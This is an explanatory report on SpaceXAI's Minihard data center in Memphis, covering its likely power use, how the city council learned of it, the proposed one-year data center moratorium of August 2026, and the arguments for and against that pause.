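| Colossus 1, first cluster | About 100,000 H100s | 130 MW | 122 | 1.3 kW |
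| Colossus 2, first cluster | About 110,000 GB200s | 210 MW | 91 | 1.9 kW |
| Colossus 2, second cluster | 110,000 GB300s | 220 MW | 64 | 2.0 kW |
| "Next phase" at Colossus 2 | At least 220,000 GB300s | Over 400 MW | Not given | About 1.8 kW |

At 1.8 kilowatts, each processor would use a little more power than a household space heater on its highest setting, and it would run day and night. That figure covers more than the chip itself. An H100 draws about 700 watts, but the first cluster at Colossus 1 used 1,300 watts per processor. The difference presumably went to other server parts, the network and perhaps some of the cooling.

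### How much electricity 400 MW is

If Minihard has the same number of GB300s as the "next phase," it should also need at least 400 MW. The second cluster at Colossus 2 used 2 kilowatts per GB300, and at that rate the total would be 440 MW.

Four hundred megawatts is about 15% of the electricity that Memphis uses, an estimate based on *XAI’s second data center could use enough electricity to power 40%* (Hardiman, 2025), which equated 1.1 GW with 40% of the city's use. That amount is also more than two and a half times the 150 MW that MLGW first expected Colossus 1 to need. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) estimates that the computing equipment there had grown to about 340 MW by June 2026. Minihard would therefore use more power than all of Colossus 1, in a building with well under half the floor area.

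Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Colossus 1 at $12.9 billion, or about $38 million per megawatt. At that rate, a 400 MW data center would cost about $15 billion. The $659 million in the permit filing, which made headlines in March, is less than a twentieth of that, so it almost certainly leaves out the processors.

The source of the power was also unclear. Minihard and Macrohardrr would together need about 800 MW, and the two clusters in the table already use 430 MW at Colossus 2. The total of about 1,230 MW is slightly more than the 1,200 MW that the permanent Southaven plant will produce, and it may not include all of the cooling. Without Minihard, the plant could supply the campus with some capacity left over.

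The company's figures may also exceed what it has installed. SpaceX says in the prospectus that Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together provide about 1 GW. But satellite images from January showed cooling equipment for only 350 MW, according to *SpaceX/xAI построит четвёртый ЦОД в Мемфисе и избавится от «нелегальных» газовых турбин* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ServerNews. The company may have added much more cooling between January and June. Still, 400 MW is best read as a target for Minihard, and as of August nobody had shown that it was using close to that much.

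### Musk's post of July 29

Musk confirmed the project on X in a reply to a user who had posted drone footage of the campus. Musk wrote that the building on the right was Minihard and that it would have the same 220,000 GB300s as "Macroharder" (another spelling of Macrohardrr) but in a "much denser configuration." Musk added that both would have "800gig NICs," network cards that can move 800 gigabits of data per second between servers. Fast links like these let a very large number of processors train one model together.

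Minihard's name reflects its size compared with Macrohardrr. It has 312,000 square feet of floor space and Macrohardrr has 810,000, so the same number of processors would be packed about 2.6 times as tightly. At 400 MW, Minihard would use nearly 1,300 watts per square foot, including stairs and corridors. Almost all of that electricity would turn into heat that the company has to remove.

The Daily Memphian had published the story by 1:11 p.m. the next day. In *SpaceXAI has built another Memphis data center*, Hardiman (2026) wrote that Musk "appeared to acknowledge" the building. The cautious wording is appropriate because Musk's statement was a one-sentence reply to a stranger's video. Wittenberg wrote on August 19 that Musk had announced the data center two weeks earlier, but the announcement had come three weeks earlier.

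Unlike the first three data centers, Minihard seems to have had no formal announcement. The Greater Memphis Chamber held a press conference for Colossus 1, though with little notice. When xAI bought the Tulane Road property for Colossus 2, the Chamber issued a press release in which Brent Mayo said the company was "committed to expanding alongside this community." The Office of Governor Tate Reeves presented Macrohardrr as part of a $20 billion investment, the largest economic development project in Mississippi's history. The council might have gone longer without knowing what the Minihard building was if nobody had flown a drone over the site or if Musk had not replied.

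### Whether the council could have known

Smiley was right that nobody had formally told the council, though the approval process did not require anyone to do so. Smiley was probably also right that most residents had not heard of the project. State Representative Justin Pearson, then running for Congress, told the Memphis Flyer in a statement that the company had built the data center "right under our noses."

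But local news had reported the filing in March, with the address and the price. Anyone could also have looked for it on Develop901, where the permitting process is open to the public, according to Hoodline's *South Memphis Fred's HQ Site Braces for Massive AI Data Center Buildout* (2026), an article about a different project. A council member who saw the March headline had almost five months to call the division and ask what a $659 million building beside Colossus 2 was for. In July, council committees were already discussing the lack of zoning rules for data centers.

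"Surprise" is accurate for the confirmation in July but overstated for the building itself. The council's stronger complaint is about the process. A public portal doesn't alert a council member, or a family in Whitehaven, to a permit application for a building that could use 15% as much electricity as the whole city, so it only helps people who already know to look for it.

### What city staff, the mayor, the utility and the Chamber knew

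The Division of Planning and Development had the application, so at least some of its staff knew about the building by early March. They may also have known its purpose, since reviewers need to know how people will use a building before they can check its fire exits, sprinklers and wiring. Plans for 220,000 processors would probably have shown that it was a data center, but there is no public record of whether xAI had submitted plans that detailed by March. It is also unclear whether anyone in the division told the mayor or the council about the building, or thought it was part of their job to do so.

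Mayor Paul Young, the utility MLGW and the Chamber do not appear to have said publicly when they learned of Minihard, and the evidence of when each did is only indirect.

Young's administration shares the planning division with the county, so the filing was in the mayor's own government. Young also met SpaceXAI's president in June to discuss the water recycling plant, and could have heard about the new building then. In *Data center investment requires new rules for growth* (Young, 2026), an opinion piece published on August 13, two weeks after Musk's post, the mayor argued that successful cities would be able to support major investment "while maintaining the trust of the people who call them home." The article shows that Young wanted new rules by then, but not whether the mayor knew about Minihard before July 29.

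By May 2025, MLGW and the company had discussed up to 1.1 GW of power for Tulane Road, but MLGW may never have received a separate request for Minihard. Hardiman reports in *SpaceXAI could have a lot more data centers this time next year* that three of the company's four data centers get part of their power from the Southaven plant. These are presumably the three on the state line, including Minihard. Hardiman also reports, in *Data centers looking to expand in Memphis but are months away*, that Doug McGowen of MLGW told the council on September 1, when discussing other companies' projects, that a large data center needs several approvals before it can connect. A data center that runs mostly on power from Mississippi could avoid much of that review. The Shelby County Health Department would also have had no permit to issue for the turbines, because they are in another state.

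According to Scientific American, McGowen told the council that "we learned at the same time as everyone else" about the halt in construction of the water plant. The remark shows that by 2026 the company did not always tell the utility about its decisions in advance.

The Chamber is the most likely of the three to have known early, since it recruited the company and had a team to help it around the clock. In August, the Chamber urged the council to reject the moratorium and promised to ensure that any additional data centers would invest sustainably in the community. The Memphis Flyer's account of that statement does not include when the Chamber learned of the fourth data center.

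In 2024, by contrast, there was good evidence that the mayor and people at the utilities knew about Colossus 1 while the council did not. The same thing may not have happened in 2026, because the company needed local officials far less. It already had the land and a power plant across the state line.

### Four data centers, three of them in Memphis

News reports from the summer of 2026 say the company has three or four data centers, and both numbers can be right, depending on which sites are counted. The Memphis Flyer wrote in August that the company "operates three data centers in the Memphis area," which leaves out Minihard. Hardiman (2026), in *SpaceXAI buys 10 acres in Southaven*, also counted three on July 30, but only on the campus at the state line. That count includes Minihard but not Colossus 1, which is in another part of Memphis.

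| Data center | Location | City and state | Condition in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | Former Electrolux factory | Memphis, Tennessee | Operating since 2024 |
| Colossus 2 | Tulane Road, Whitehaven | Memphis, Tennessee | Operating since January 2026 |
| Macrohardrr | Former warehouse beside Colossus 2 | Southaven, Mississippi | Still being fitted out |
| Minihard | 5414 Tulane Road, beside Colossus 2 | Memphis, Tennessee | Under construction or newly built |

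The Memphis council can make rules for three of the four sites, but not for Macrohardrr, even though that building is next door to Colossus 2.

The road name adds to the confusion because Tulane Road continues into Mississippi. On September 1, Southaven's aldermen approved the design of another SpaceXAI building at 8425 Tulane Road, on land that the city had used for police and fire training. A city planner described it as a "data storage facility" of roughly 660,000 square feet, more than twice the size of Minihard, according to Strebig (2026), in *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap*. Southaven's elected officials voted in public on the design and had a description of the building's use, while Memphis council members had neither a vote nor a description for Minihard. The vote still gave Southaven little control. Charlie Hoots, the only alderman to vote no, said he wished the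 city had an ordinance on data centers.

Musk has also confirmed that two new sites at Colossus 2 are under development, according to the Daily Memphian's *Musk confirms two additional sites near Macrohard data center*. The count of four is as of August 2026 and will rise if the company finishes these buildings.

### How far along Minihard was in August

In late July and August, sources variously described Minihard as planned, under construction or finished. Cleanroom Technology's *Musk confirms fourth SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis* reported "plans" for it. Smiley said that the company was already building it. Hardiman wrote in a July 30 headline that SpaceXAI "has built" it, and within days that the company "operates four data centers in the Mid-South." Broadband Breakfast reported in one article both that the company was "preparing to construct" the building and that drone footage showed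 it "under construction."

Trade directories are inconsistent about whether Minihard is operating. Baxtel's *xAI* page for Minihard lists it as fully operational but also describes a "planned" investment. Data Center Map's *5414 Tulane Road* describes the data center at the same address as planned, but its text repeats the details of the March permit filing, so it may be out of date.

The drone footage and Musk's reply are better evidence. The building already existed on July 29, so "planned" is wrong. But Musk wrote that it "will have" 220,000 processors, so they were not all in place yet.

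The timing supports the same conclusion. July 29 was 148 days after the Daily Memphian reported the permit filing. SpaceX says in the prospectus that a 100 MW data center built on empty land typically takes about two years, and its record times at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 were for filling existing buildings. Its fastest cluster, with 110,000 GB300s, took 64 days. Two clusters of that size installed one after the other would take 128 days, so if SpaceXAI had begun filling Minihard on the day of Musk's post, it would have finished in early December. It may have started earlier, worked on several floors at once, or switched on some of the processors before the rest arrived.

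Hardiman's phrase "operates four" was probably imprecise, since the four have to include Macrohardrr. In July, *1.2-Gig Musk Data Center Rises in Southhaven, Mississippi* (Stiles, 2026) reported that workers were still installing server racks there and that the company expected to finish the project in the first quarter of 2027.

Most likely, Minihard's structure was up or nearly up in August and the company was still installing the equipment. Some of the processors may have been running. By then a pause on new approvals was unlikely to stop Minihard, and Smiley's ordinance was mainly about data centers that might come next.

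## The August ordinance and which projects it would have stopped

Hardiman's *Could Memphis ban data centers?* reports that the council discussed potential zoning changes for data centers on July 7, 2026, three weeks before Musk's post about Minihard. The city also expected to include a strategy for data centers in an update of Memphis 3.0, its comprehensive plan, according to the Tri-State Defender. The plan describes how the city wants its neighborhoods to develop and guides later zoning decisions, but staff check permit applications against the Unified Development Code, so adding a strategy to the plan would not by itself have stopped a data center.

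The council had no data center ordinance to vote on that day. Memphis City Council's *City Council Meeting Agenda* (2026) lists only one case from the Division of Planning and Development, a special use permit for a childcare center on Millbrook Avenue. The permit needed a council resolution even though nobody had opposed it at the Land Use Control Board, while SpaceXAI's $659 million building on Tulane Road apparently needed only staff approval.

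In July, before Musk's post, the city was already planning to write new data center rules while staff kept approving buildings under the old ones. The post led the sponsors to propose in August that the city stop approvals first.

### The votes on August 18

The moratorium first appeared on an agenda the council posted late in the week before its August 18 meeting. On August 17, the Memphis Flyer could not yet report how the ordinance would define a data center, how long the pause would last or how it would affect SpaceXAI. None of the sponsors had commented publicly.

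On Tuesday a committee approved the ordinance and sent it to the full council for a first reading the same afternoon. In committee, council member Janika White asked whether a moratorium could expose the city to lawsuits or have other "collateral consequences." Smiley said the city had no rules on how close a data center could be to schools and homes, how much noise it could make, or what it should invest in the community. Council chair Jana Swearengen-Washington wanted training programs and hiring commitments as well.

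All thirteen members, including White, then voted yes; seven votes were needed. This was the first of three readings, and the vote committed members to very little because the ordinance could still be amended. In October the same council split evenly over a longer version.

Local reports all name Smiley and Swearengen-Washington as sponsors but disagree about the third. The Memphis Flyer's Monday article named Yolanda Cooper-Sutton, who had opposed the company since 2024. Its Tuesday article instead named Jerri Green, who represents District 2 and was the Democratic candidate for governor of Tennessee. Blackmore also named Green a week later. The Monday article was written when few details were available, but the Tuesday article quotes the ordinance's definition of a data center, so its reporter had seen at least part of the text. Green was therefore very probably the third sponsor of the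 version the council voted on, though Cooper-Sutton may have been listed on an earlier one.

### What counted as a data center

Under the ordinance, any building, campus or other structure counted as a data center if it was "primarily designed for" holding or running servers, storage devices, network hardware, "telecommunications infrastructure" or other electronics that process, send or store digital information. The definition also covered anything that supports that equipment, such as cooling systems, backup generators, substations and batteries.

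This definition is broad. It has no minimum size or power demand, and it doesn't mention artificial intelligence. It covers a 400 MW building full of GPUs, but also a telephone company's switching building and arguably the equipment hut beside a cell tower.

Other cities wrote narrower ordinances. Savannah, Georgia, wrote one for data centers of at least 10 MW. Little Rock's *Temporary Hyperscale Data Center Moratorium & Public Review Ordinance* is limited to "hyperscale" data centers, the industry's term for the very largest ones, and lets applicants request relief from the pause. The Memphis sponsors were worried about noise, strain on the grid and pollution, all of which depend heavily on size. Every SpaceXAI data center is far above 10 MW, so the sponsors would have given up little by adopting a threshold like Savannah's.

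The phrase "primarily designed for" excludes many places that merely contain servers, such as an office building with a server room. It is less clear about conversions, which matter in Memphis because SpaceXAI put Colossus 1 in the old Electrolux appliance factory. A developer could argue that such a building was designed for making ovens. The city could answer that the plans submitted for the permit are also a design, and that they show a data center. The city's answer seems stronger, but Savannah avoided the argument by expressly barring developers from turning a warehouse or factory into a data center if it has at least 200,000 square feet. That rule would cover a building like the Electrolux plant, which is almost four times that size.

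### The permits it would have blocked

512 Pixels' *Memphis Moves Forward on Proposed 12-Month Data Center Moratorium* quotes the ordinance's title, under which the city would suspend the "acceptance, processing, approval, and issuance" of building, zoning and land use permits and "other associated infrastructure permits." Working from a copy of the ordinance, Hardiman, in *Council committee passes data center pause*, summarized it as a halt on building permits and site plans for new data centers. Hardiman (2026), in *Fight about data center pause builds at City Hall*, described it the same way on September 1, so the sponsors had apparently not narrowed it in the meantime.

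Building permits and site plans are the approvals that matter most for a by-right project. If the ordinance had paused only rezonings and special use permits, it would not have applied to a project like Minihard.

The four nouns in the title name the steps in handling a permit application. Staff accept it, reviewers process it, an official approves it, and the applicant receives the permit. Refusing to accept applications avoids most of the problems that stopping only the last step would have created. Developers could have filed and completed review during the pause, then received their permits the day it ended. They might also have argued that their applications should be judged under the old rules.

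Memphis probably borrowed the language from Nashville. The title of a moratorium introduced there on June 8, given in The Pamphleteer's *BL2026-1448* (2026), has the same four nouns in the same order. The Nashville title covers "zoning, building, or grading permits." A grading permit allows a builder to move earth before construction starts. The Memphis title doesn't mention grading, but its phrase about infrastructure could cover grading permits, as well as permits for a substation or a water main. The phrase is less likely to cover air permits for gas turbines, because the county health department issues those.

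### One year, and how it would end

The pause was to last one year, presumably starting after the third reading, because an ordinance that has passed only one reading is not yet in force. If the original version had passed in October 2026, the pause would have lasted until about October 2027.

This left several weeks when everyone knew a pause might be coming but staff could still accept applications, so a developer with drawings ready had a good reason to file them. One way to close that gap is to include a declaration of emergency, which made Oklahoma City's moratorium ordinance effective immediately, according to a city memo.

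Existing data centers in Memphis could keep operating, according to both Wittenberg and 512 Pixels. News reports mention no other exemption. Oklahoma City's ordinance, by comparison, exempted some rezoning requests that were already pending and included an appeals process.

The city was to spend the year writing guidelines and regulations for data centers into the Unified Development Code (Dries, 2026, *City Council talks data center pause and votes on new MATA board*). The usual procedure for changing the code includes two public hearings, but Protect Our Aquifer asked the council to give voting seats to residents directly affected by data centers, alongside experts from different industries. This suggests that the group did not think the usual procedure would give residents enough say.

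Some of the sponsors' aims would also have fit poorly in the zoning code. The code is suited to setting a minimum distance from homes, limiting noise or requiring a public hearing, but hiring commitments and training programs usually belong in a separate agreement with the company.

Memphis and the county share the code, but the council could pause approvals only inside the city, so a developer could still have applied to build just beyond the city limits. On September 1, Sarah Houston of Protect Our Aquifer asked for a joint city-county ordinance, according to the Memphis Flyer.

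The pause could also have ended early. Council attorney Allan Wade told members that once the city had rules in place, "the moratorium is not needed anymore," and that the council could not extend it indefinitely. His comment does not make clear whether the pause would have ended automatically when the rules passed or the council would have had to repeal it. Without new rules by the end of the year, Memphis would have gone back to the old code, under which staff could approve the next data center as they had the earlier ones.

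### What it would have meant for SpaceXAI

Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 would have kept running under the ordinance, and they could probably have kept growing, at least indoors. Colossus 1's GPU count and power demand had already more than doubled inside the old factory. Work like this may need electrical or mechanical permits, but it doesn't create a new data center in the ordinary sense. The ordinance would have limited the number of buildings, but much of what residents objected to, including electricity and water demand, depends on the equipment inside them.

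The ordinance would probably not have stopped Minihard either. The building was standing by July 29, so SpaceXAI had presumably received its building permit by then. A halt on issuing permits does not cancel those already issued, and a builder who holds one may have a vested right to finish. The ordinance might still have affected the project if it needed other permits, such as for a later phase of electrical work. But the council could not have completed its three votes before September, and construction was advancing every week.

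Some people at the August meeting may have expected the ordinance to do more. Blackmore reports that Swearengen-Washington said the pause would let the city analyze the environmental impact of what Blackmore calls "the proposed fourth data center." The city could have studied Minihard during the year, but it could not have used this ordinance to make the project start over.

The ordinance would most clearly have stopped new buildings for which SpaceXAI had no permit yet, even on land the company already owned. SpaceXAI had plenty of room to build around the old factory and on Tulane Road, but the ordinance would have kept it from starting another Minihard there for a year.

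An addition to an existing data center is harder to classify. Because the definition includes a "campus," SpaceXAI could have argued that a new wing, or a separate building next door, was part of an existing data center. SpaceX described Colossus 2 this way in its share prospectus, calling 220,000 additional processors the site's "next phase of expansion." But the definition also covers "any building" designed mainly for servers, so a new wing or hall could qualify by itself.

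The city would have had the better argument that the pause covered a separate building on an existing campus. Smiley proposed the pause because of such a building, so reading the ordinance to allow the next one would be strange. Either side could have won an argument over a modest addition to a building already full of servers. The council could have prevented these disputes by including one sentence on whether the pause covered expansions.

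### Industrial land

Before the text was public, Hardiman reported that all of Musk's existing local data centers were in industrial districts and were "unlikely to be affected by an ordinance." The prediction was correct, but because the data centers already existed, not because of their zoning.

The pause probably covered industrial land, although the report could easily be read as exempting it. Data centers usually go in industrial districts, so an exemption would have made the pause nearly useless. The Daily Memphian reported that developers in Olive Branch, a Mississippi suburb near Southaven, could build data centers by right in industrial zones because the code allowed storage warehouses there, and a data center could arguably count as one. Memphis also had no language restricting data centers.

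The reference to industrial districts would make more sense if it described the zoning changes that council members were discussing in July, which might have kept data centers out of residential and commercial areas while leaving industrial areas alone. The August ordinance stopped permits for new data centers throughout the city, and neither its title nor Hardiman's later summaries mention an exception for any district.

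### A hospital's servers, and other companies

If a Memphis hospital had applied to put up a small building for its patient-record servers, the city would have had to refuse the application for a year, because a building whose main purpose is to house servers would count as a data center. The ordinance would probably not have applied if the hospital had put the same servers in a spare room in the hospital, because a hospital is designed mainly for treating patients.

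That is a strange result for a law prompted by a building as large as Minihard. A separate exemption or a waiver could have fixed it. So could Savannah's 10 MW threshold, because a small server building would use far less power than that. Probably none of the sponsors wanted to stop a hospital from storing its records, but permit staff have to apply the definition they are given.

The pause would also have applied to other developers, such as the one planning a large data center at the former South Memphis headquarters of Fred's, a discount store chain. It might have delayed them by less than a full year, because large projects also have to wait for approval to connect to the grid. If the utility continued its review during the pause, a company that would have spent most of the year waiting for electricity anyway could have lost little time. The pause would have delayed SpaceXAI more, because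 the company had its own power plant across the state line.

### The next buildings went to Southaven

SpaceXAI could also build in Southaven. On September 1, the day of the Memphis council's second reading, Southaven's aldermen approved a building that would join three other known data centers on the same campus, according to Hardiman's *SpaceXAI planning data center on land bought from Southaven*.

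By early November Musk had announced plans for two sites, according to ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026), which relays a report by the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics. Gun Range, the site from the September vote, is a former police and fire training ground. Spam, in Southaven, is a former warehouse for the canned meat.

| Site | Land | Buildings | Planned use | Opening date Musk expected |
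|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun Range | About 56 acres | Two new one-story buildings | Training AI models | End of November 2026 |
| Spam | About 53 acres | One converted one-story warehouse | Running trained models for users | December 2026 |

The two sites are to hold about 420,000 GB300 processors in total, almost twice as many as Minihard. They would need roughly 760 MW at the 1.8 kilowatts per processor implied by SpaceX's prospectus.

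Musk's plans would also put most of Colossus 2's processors outside Memphis. The original building on Tulane Road would have 330,000 processors and Minihard 220,000, a total of 550,000 in Tennessee. Macrohardrr and the two new sites would have 640,000 in Mississippi. The Memphis council can't pause a building permit in Southaven, even for a data center on the same campus as two in Memphis.

The proposed moratorium probably did not cause this shift. Southaven's aldermen approved the Gun Range design only two weeks after the first reading in Memphis, and the company must have started on the design and the land deal earlier. But with the new sites, a one-year pause in Memphis might have done little to slow the company as a whole. Musk expected Gun Range to open about 90 days after the aldermen's vote. Even if it took three times as long, it would open before the end of a one-year pause that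 began in October 2026.

Nearby towns could make their own rules. Olive Branch officials began discussing data centers in June, to avoid a situation like the ones in Memphis and Southaven, and by the end of the summer they had adopted limits on noise and on how close a data center could be to homes. The rules took effect immediately, but they don't apply in Southaven, where Gun Range and Spam are.

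In October SpaceXAI disclosed that the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality had sent a notice to its subsidiary MZX Tech about construction in Southaven. According to ServerNews, the agency alleged that earthmoving and construction had begun before the work was covered by the state's stormwater permit for large building sites. It sought penalties of up to $25,000 per day of violation, or about $6.1 million in total for three sites. SpaceXAI said it was cooperating.

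## The case for and against a pause (August 2026)

Supporters and opponents of the pause agreed that it would do nothing about the data centers already running in Memphis. Protect Our Aquifer supported the pause but acknowledged that it would not "close or reverse" any existing facility, the Memphis Flyer reported. Six days later, Lomax (2026), in *We can have data centers while also protecting Memphis and Memphians*, made the same point as an objection, writing that a pause would leave "the plants already running exactly where they are." Kelly Lomax is chief financial officer of Dunavant Enterprises and president of its logistics company.

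The Greater Memphis Chamber, the main opponent of the pause, said it also wanted new data centers to benefit the community. So the argument was mostly about whether the city should stop approving them while it set conditions, and what that would cost.

### The council's complaint

Smiley based his case for the pause on how the council had learned about Minihard. "We can't say we represent people if we're not doing our job," he told the August 18 meeting. He had been more protective of xAI in 2025. At a committee meeting that year, he cut off Yolanda Cooper-Sutton's microphone for getting personal after she told xAI's Brent Mayo that his boss "does not do good business," according to the Memphis Flyer.

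Opponents did not really dispute the complaint. Lomax wrote that some neighbors "feel unheard, and that is a gap we have to close." The company had broken no rule by keeping quiet, but Smiley's point was that no rule required it to speak.

Once a pause ended, staff could again have approved a data center without telling the council, unless the council had changed the code in the meantime. The direct remedy is a rule requiring public notice or a council vote. Protect Our Aquifer included public notice in its list of minimum standards. On September 1 its director, Sarah Houston, also asked the council to ban city officials from signing nondisclosure agreements, the Memphis Flyer reported. MLGW officials had signed such agreements before Colossus 1.

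Council member Rhonda Logan said in October that "the only thing that we can do is land use," according to the West Kentucky Star. She added that Musk had been able to open his data center because the land was zoned industrial.

### Writing rules with or without a pause

Jana Swearengen-Washington, the council chair, said the ordinance was a pause, not a ban. She wanted the city to use the time for "a full review of noise, environmental impact, and infrastructure strain," Word in Black reported. Protect Our Aquifer described the pause as twelve months to write rules that "should have existed for over two years." The group's other minimum standards concerned where data centers get their water, how much they pollute the air and what they give the community.

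One argument against the pause is that a city can write rules without stopping construction. Lomax wrote that a blanket moratorium "fixes none of the problems." Commentary from outside Memphis also emphasizes the rules more than the pause. *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, from the think tank Brookings, takes that position in its title. *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, from the law firm WilmerHale, notes that many cities lift their moratoriums or let them lapse once permanent standards are in place. The firm suggests that those standards may matter more than the pause to a company planning a project.

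This is a good argument for writing rules, but in Memphis it doesn't account for how fast SpaceXAI builds. The company says it finished Colossus 1 in 122 days. Minihard was standing within five months of the first news of its permit application. A change to the Unified Development Code needs two public hearings and three council votes. Even the moratorium, which was much simpler than a full set of rules, took from mid-August to late October to reach a final vote. Without a pause, the company could have applied for another building and perhaps finished it while the council was still holding hearings.

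The supporters' case for a full year was weaker. The council could have amended the code at any time after June 2024, and Olive Branch, the Mississippi suburb, adopted limits on noise and distance from homes in one summer. Rules on water and power would take longer because the city would need information from the utilities and the companies. Brookings notes that estimates of data centers' effects vary widely because analysts can't get the companies' own data. Unless the city required companies to disclose that data, a year of study might not have produced the full review Swearengen-Washington wanted.

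The proposal did prompt the council to act. Memphis had gone two years without any data center rules, but two weeks after the first vote, council members Philip Spinosa and Jeff Warren each presented a set. Community organizer Amber Sherman objected that Spinosa had responded to a clear request for a moratorium with a framework "we didn't ask for."

Richard Massey, a community organizer and University of Memphis student, made a broader case for limits in *Other cities have limited data center development. Memphis can too* (Massey, 2026). He wrote that residents had been offered "a false choice" between data centers without safeguards and being left behind. The headline of Lomax's column, published the same day, rejects the same choice.

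### The neighborhoods beside the data centers

State Representative Justin Pearson, whose district includes Boxtown, lives three miles from Colossus 1. He called the ordinance "an important step in the right direction" and said that "people should never be sacrificed to serve technology." His brother KeShaun, who runs Memphis Community Against Pollution, also wanted a moratorium.

Cooper-Sutton argued that companies had put all of the city's existing data centers in Black neighborhoods, according to Word In Black's *Memphis May Pause Its AI Boom Then Start It Right Back Up* (2026). (The article also calls her a co-sponsor of the moratorium, so she may have joined the three members who sponsored it in August.) Her description fits SpaceXAI's sites near Boxtown and in Whitehaven, but it is harder to check for the rest. In August, Smart City Memphis, a local commentary site, counted 13 data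 centers in the city, most of which have attracted little attention.

More than 60% of Memphis residents are Black, so even if companies chose sites at random, many data centers would be in Black neighborhoods. But people in Boxtown also objected that xAI was adding to the heavy industry already near their neighborhood.

A pause could have spared Boxtown and Whitehaven another data center for a year, since SpaceXAI's spare land in Memphis is close to both. It could not have reduced pollution from the turbines in Southaven, where the council has no authority, and it might have encouraged the company to build more there. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* warns that developers sometimes respond to local opposition by moving to a neighboring place with weaker protections, where they affect the same people. The institute cites Memphis as an example and wants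 a national moratorium for this reason.

Permanent rules that allowed data centers only in industrial districts would keep them away from most homes but might steer them toward neighborhoods that already have industry nearby. On September 1, Cooper-Sutton complained that the proposed rules did not address this.

### Memphis's competitive position

The Chamber opposed the pause because it believed Memphis has the resources data centers need. Other communities oppose data centers, it said, because "they lack the power, infrastructure, water capacity, or logistical footprint to support them." It argued that a moratorium would give up Memphis's advantage just when the city's competitive position "has never been stronger."

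The Chamber's explanation for the opposition elsewhere is mostly wrong. Nashville and Knox County had already paused data centers, and both get their electricity from TVA, as Memphis does. Pennsylvania produces far more electricity than it uses, yet 74% of its voters opposed an AI data center in their community in a July Quinnipiac poll. Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) cites the poll and reports that Republicans, Democrats and independents agreed. Texas fits the Chamber's account better, because its governor had just ordered regulators to freeze approvals for data centers seeking grid connections until the state finished an audit.

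These pauses, along with New York's one-year halt on permits for its largest data centers, left developers with fewer places to build. A city that kept approving projects could therefore expect more offers, which supports the Chamber's argument. But developers with fewer options also have more reason to accept a city's conditions, or to wait while it writes them. If Memphis really had power and water that other cities lacked, it could ask developers for more.

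The Chamber's claim about water was also weaker than it sounded, because SpaceXAI had stopped work on the recycling plant that would have supplied industrial cooling water. Without it, a large new data center might have had to use drinking water from the aquifer. Logistics matter most during construction, when trucks bring in the equipment. Power was the most important of the three advantages and is the easiest to test.

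### Whether Memphis has power to spare

Memphis's utility, MLGW, buys power from TVA, which also serves Nashville, Knoxville and most of the rest of Tennessee. A new data center in Memphis therefore competes with projects elsewhere in the region for the same generating capacity, though a site near a strong power line or substation may have an advantage.

Data centers in Shelby County already accounted for at least 1,000 MW of demand, compared with less than 25 MW in Davidson County, which includes Nashville, according to US Department of Energy data reported by the Nashville Scene. If all of that power came from the grid, it would equal more than a third of the electricity Memphis uses. Some of it probably doesn't, because Colossus 2 gets part of its power from the turbines in Southaven.

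Pending requests for grid connections amounted to five times existing data center demand, according to the Scene's summary of a July report by ThinkTennessee, a nonpartisan think tank. Many of those projects may never be built. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy's *Mayor Young hopes for clarity on data centers, TVA rates at open session* quotes a warning about "a phenomenal amount of speculation in this market." Even so, on August 20 TVA changed its policy for new loads above 100 MW so that it would connect them in line with its capacity and priorities. TVA would have less need for such a policy if it had plenty of power available at once.

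ThinkTennessee was more optimistic in its August report, *Powering the Boom* (2026), which says that existing capacity "can help absorb new data center load without new plants." A utility builds for the few hours when demand is highest, such as a very hot afternoon, so it has capacity left over at most other times. A data center that cuts its use during peak hours can run on this spare capacity for the rest of the year. ThinkTennessee recommended programs to encourage this, along with equipment that gets more out of existing power lines, but said the region would still need new transmission lines.

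A company training an AI model around the clock may not want to slow down at peak hours. It can switch to its own generators instead, and SpaceXAI was building a 1,200 MW plant in Southaven. But that plant burns gas and is in Mississippi, so it is little evidence of whether Memphis has electricity to offer. The company brought in turbines because the grid could not supply enough power in time, which may suggest that Memphis does not.

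Justin Pearson wrote in an op-ed for the Commercial Appeal, a Memphis newspaper, that SpaceXAI's four data centers would need 2 GW, enough for a million homes. That is close to figures Musk has given, but it is the planned total, not what the buildings were using in August. If the company reaches 2 GW, it would need about 800 MW from the grid or other turbines beyond what the permanent plant supplies. That 800 MW equals almost 30% of the electricity Memphis uses.

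The Chamber was probably right that Memphis could power more data centers over several years, especially smaller ones or ones that could cut their power use at peak times. But there is little evidence that the grid could quickly supply another data center the size of Minihard. If a project would have been waiting for a grid connection anyway, a year's pause would have done it less harm than the Chamber implied.

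Residents also worried about paying for all this through their bills, and TVA was already addressing that without a moratorium. At the same August 20 meeting in Memphis, its board created a separate rate for data centers, about 10% higher on average than they had been paying. Data centers above 5 MW would also pay a capacity charge, and existing customers would move to the new rate over three years. Mayor Paul Young and Doug McGowen of MLGW supported the change, according to The Daily Memphian's *What we do and don’t know about TVA’s data center rate hikes* (2026). They presumably did not expect a 10% increase to drive developers away.

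### Bargaining with a company that has already built

The Chamber said a pause would surrender Memphis's "leverage," by which it meant the city's ability to attract companies. Swearengen-Washington wanted the city to have leverage over those companies, so that it could get hiring commitments, training programs and community benefits from them. She said a pause would give the city "time and a voice." Spinosa preferred new rules to a halt in construction, but he agreed that Memphis had asked for too little, telling a committee on September 1, "We have not exercised our leverage to benefit the entire community."

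The city had more leverage in early 2024, before xAI had chosen a site, and again in 2025, when the company needed city land for the water plant. The city did not get a binding promise to finish that plant. After work stopped in 2026, SpaceXAI's president, Michael Nicolls, promised Young that it would restart. Residents then asked city leaders to get the promise in a written agreement, the Memphis Flyer reported. In August, Protect Our Aquifer asked again for a detailed schedule and a completion date.

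A pause would have given the city new leverage, because staff otherwise had to approve any data center that met the existing code. Scientific American cited an estimate that an AI data center earns $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, a 400 MW building that opened a year late would lose $4 billion to $4.8 billion in revenue. The $100 million needed to finish the water plant would equal eight or nine days of that revenue. If SpaceXAI could have built its next data center only in Memphis, it would have had a strong reason to make a deal.

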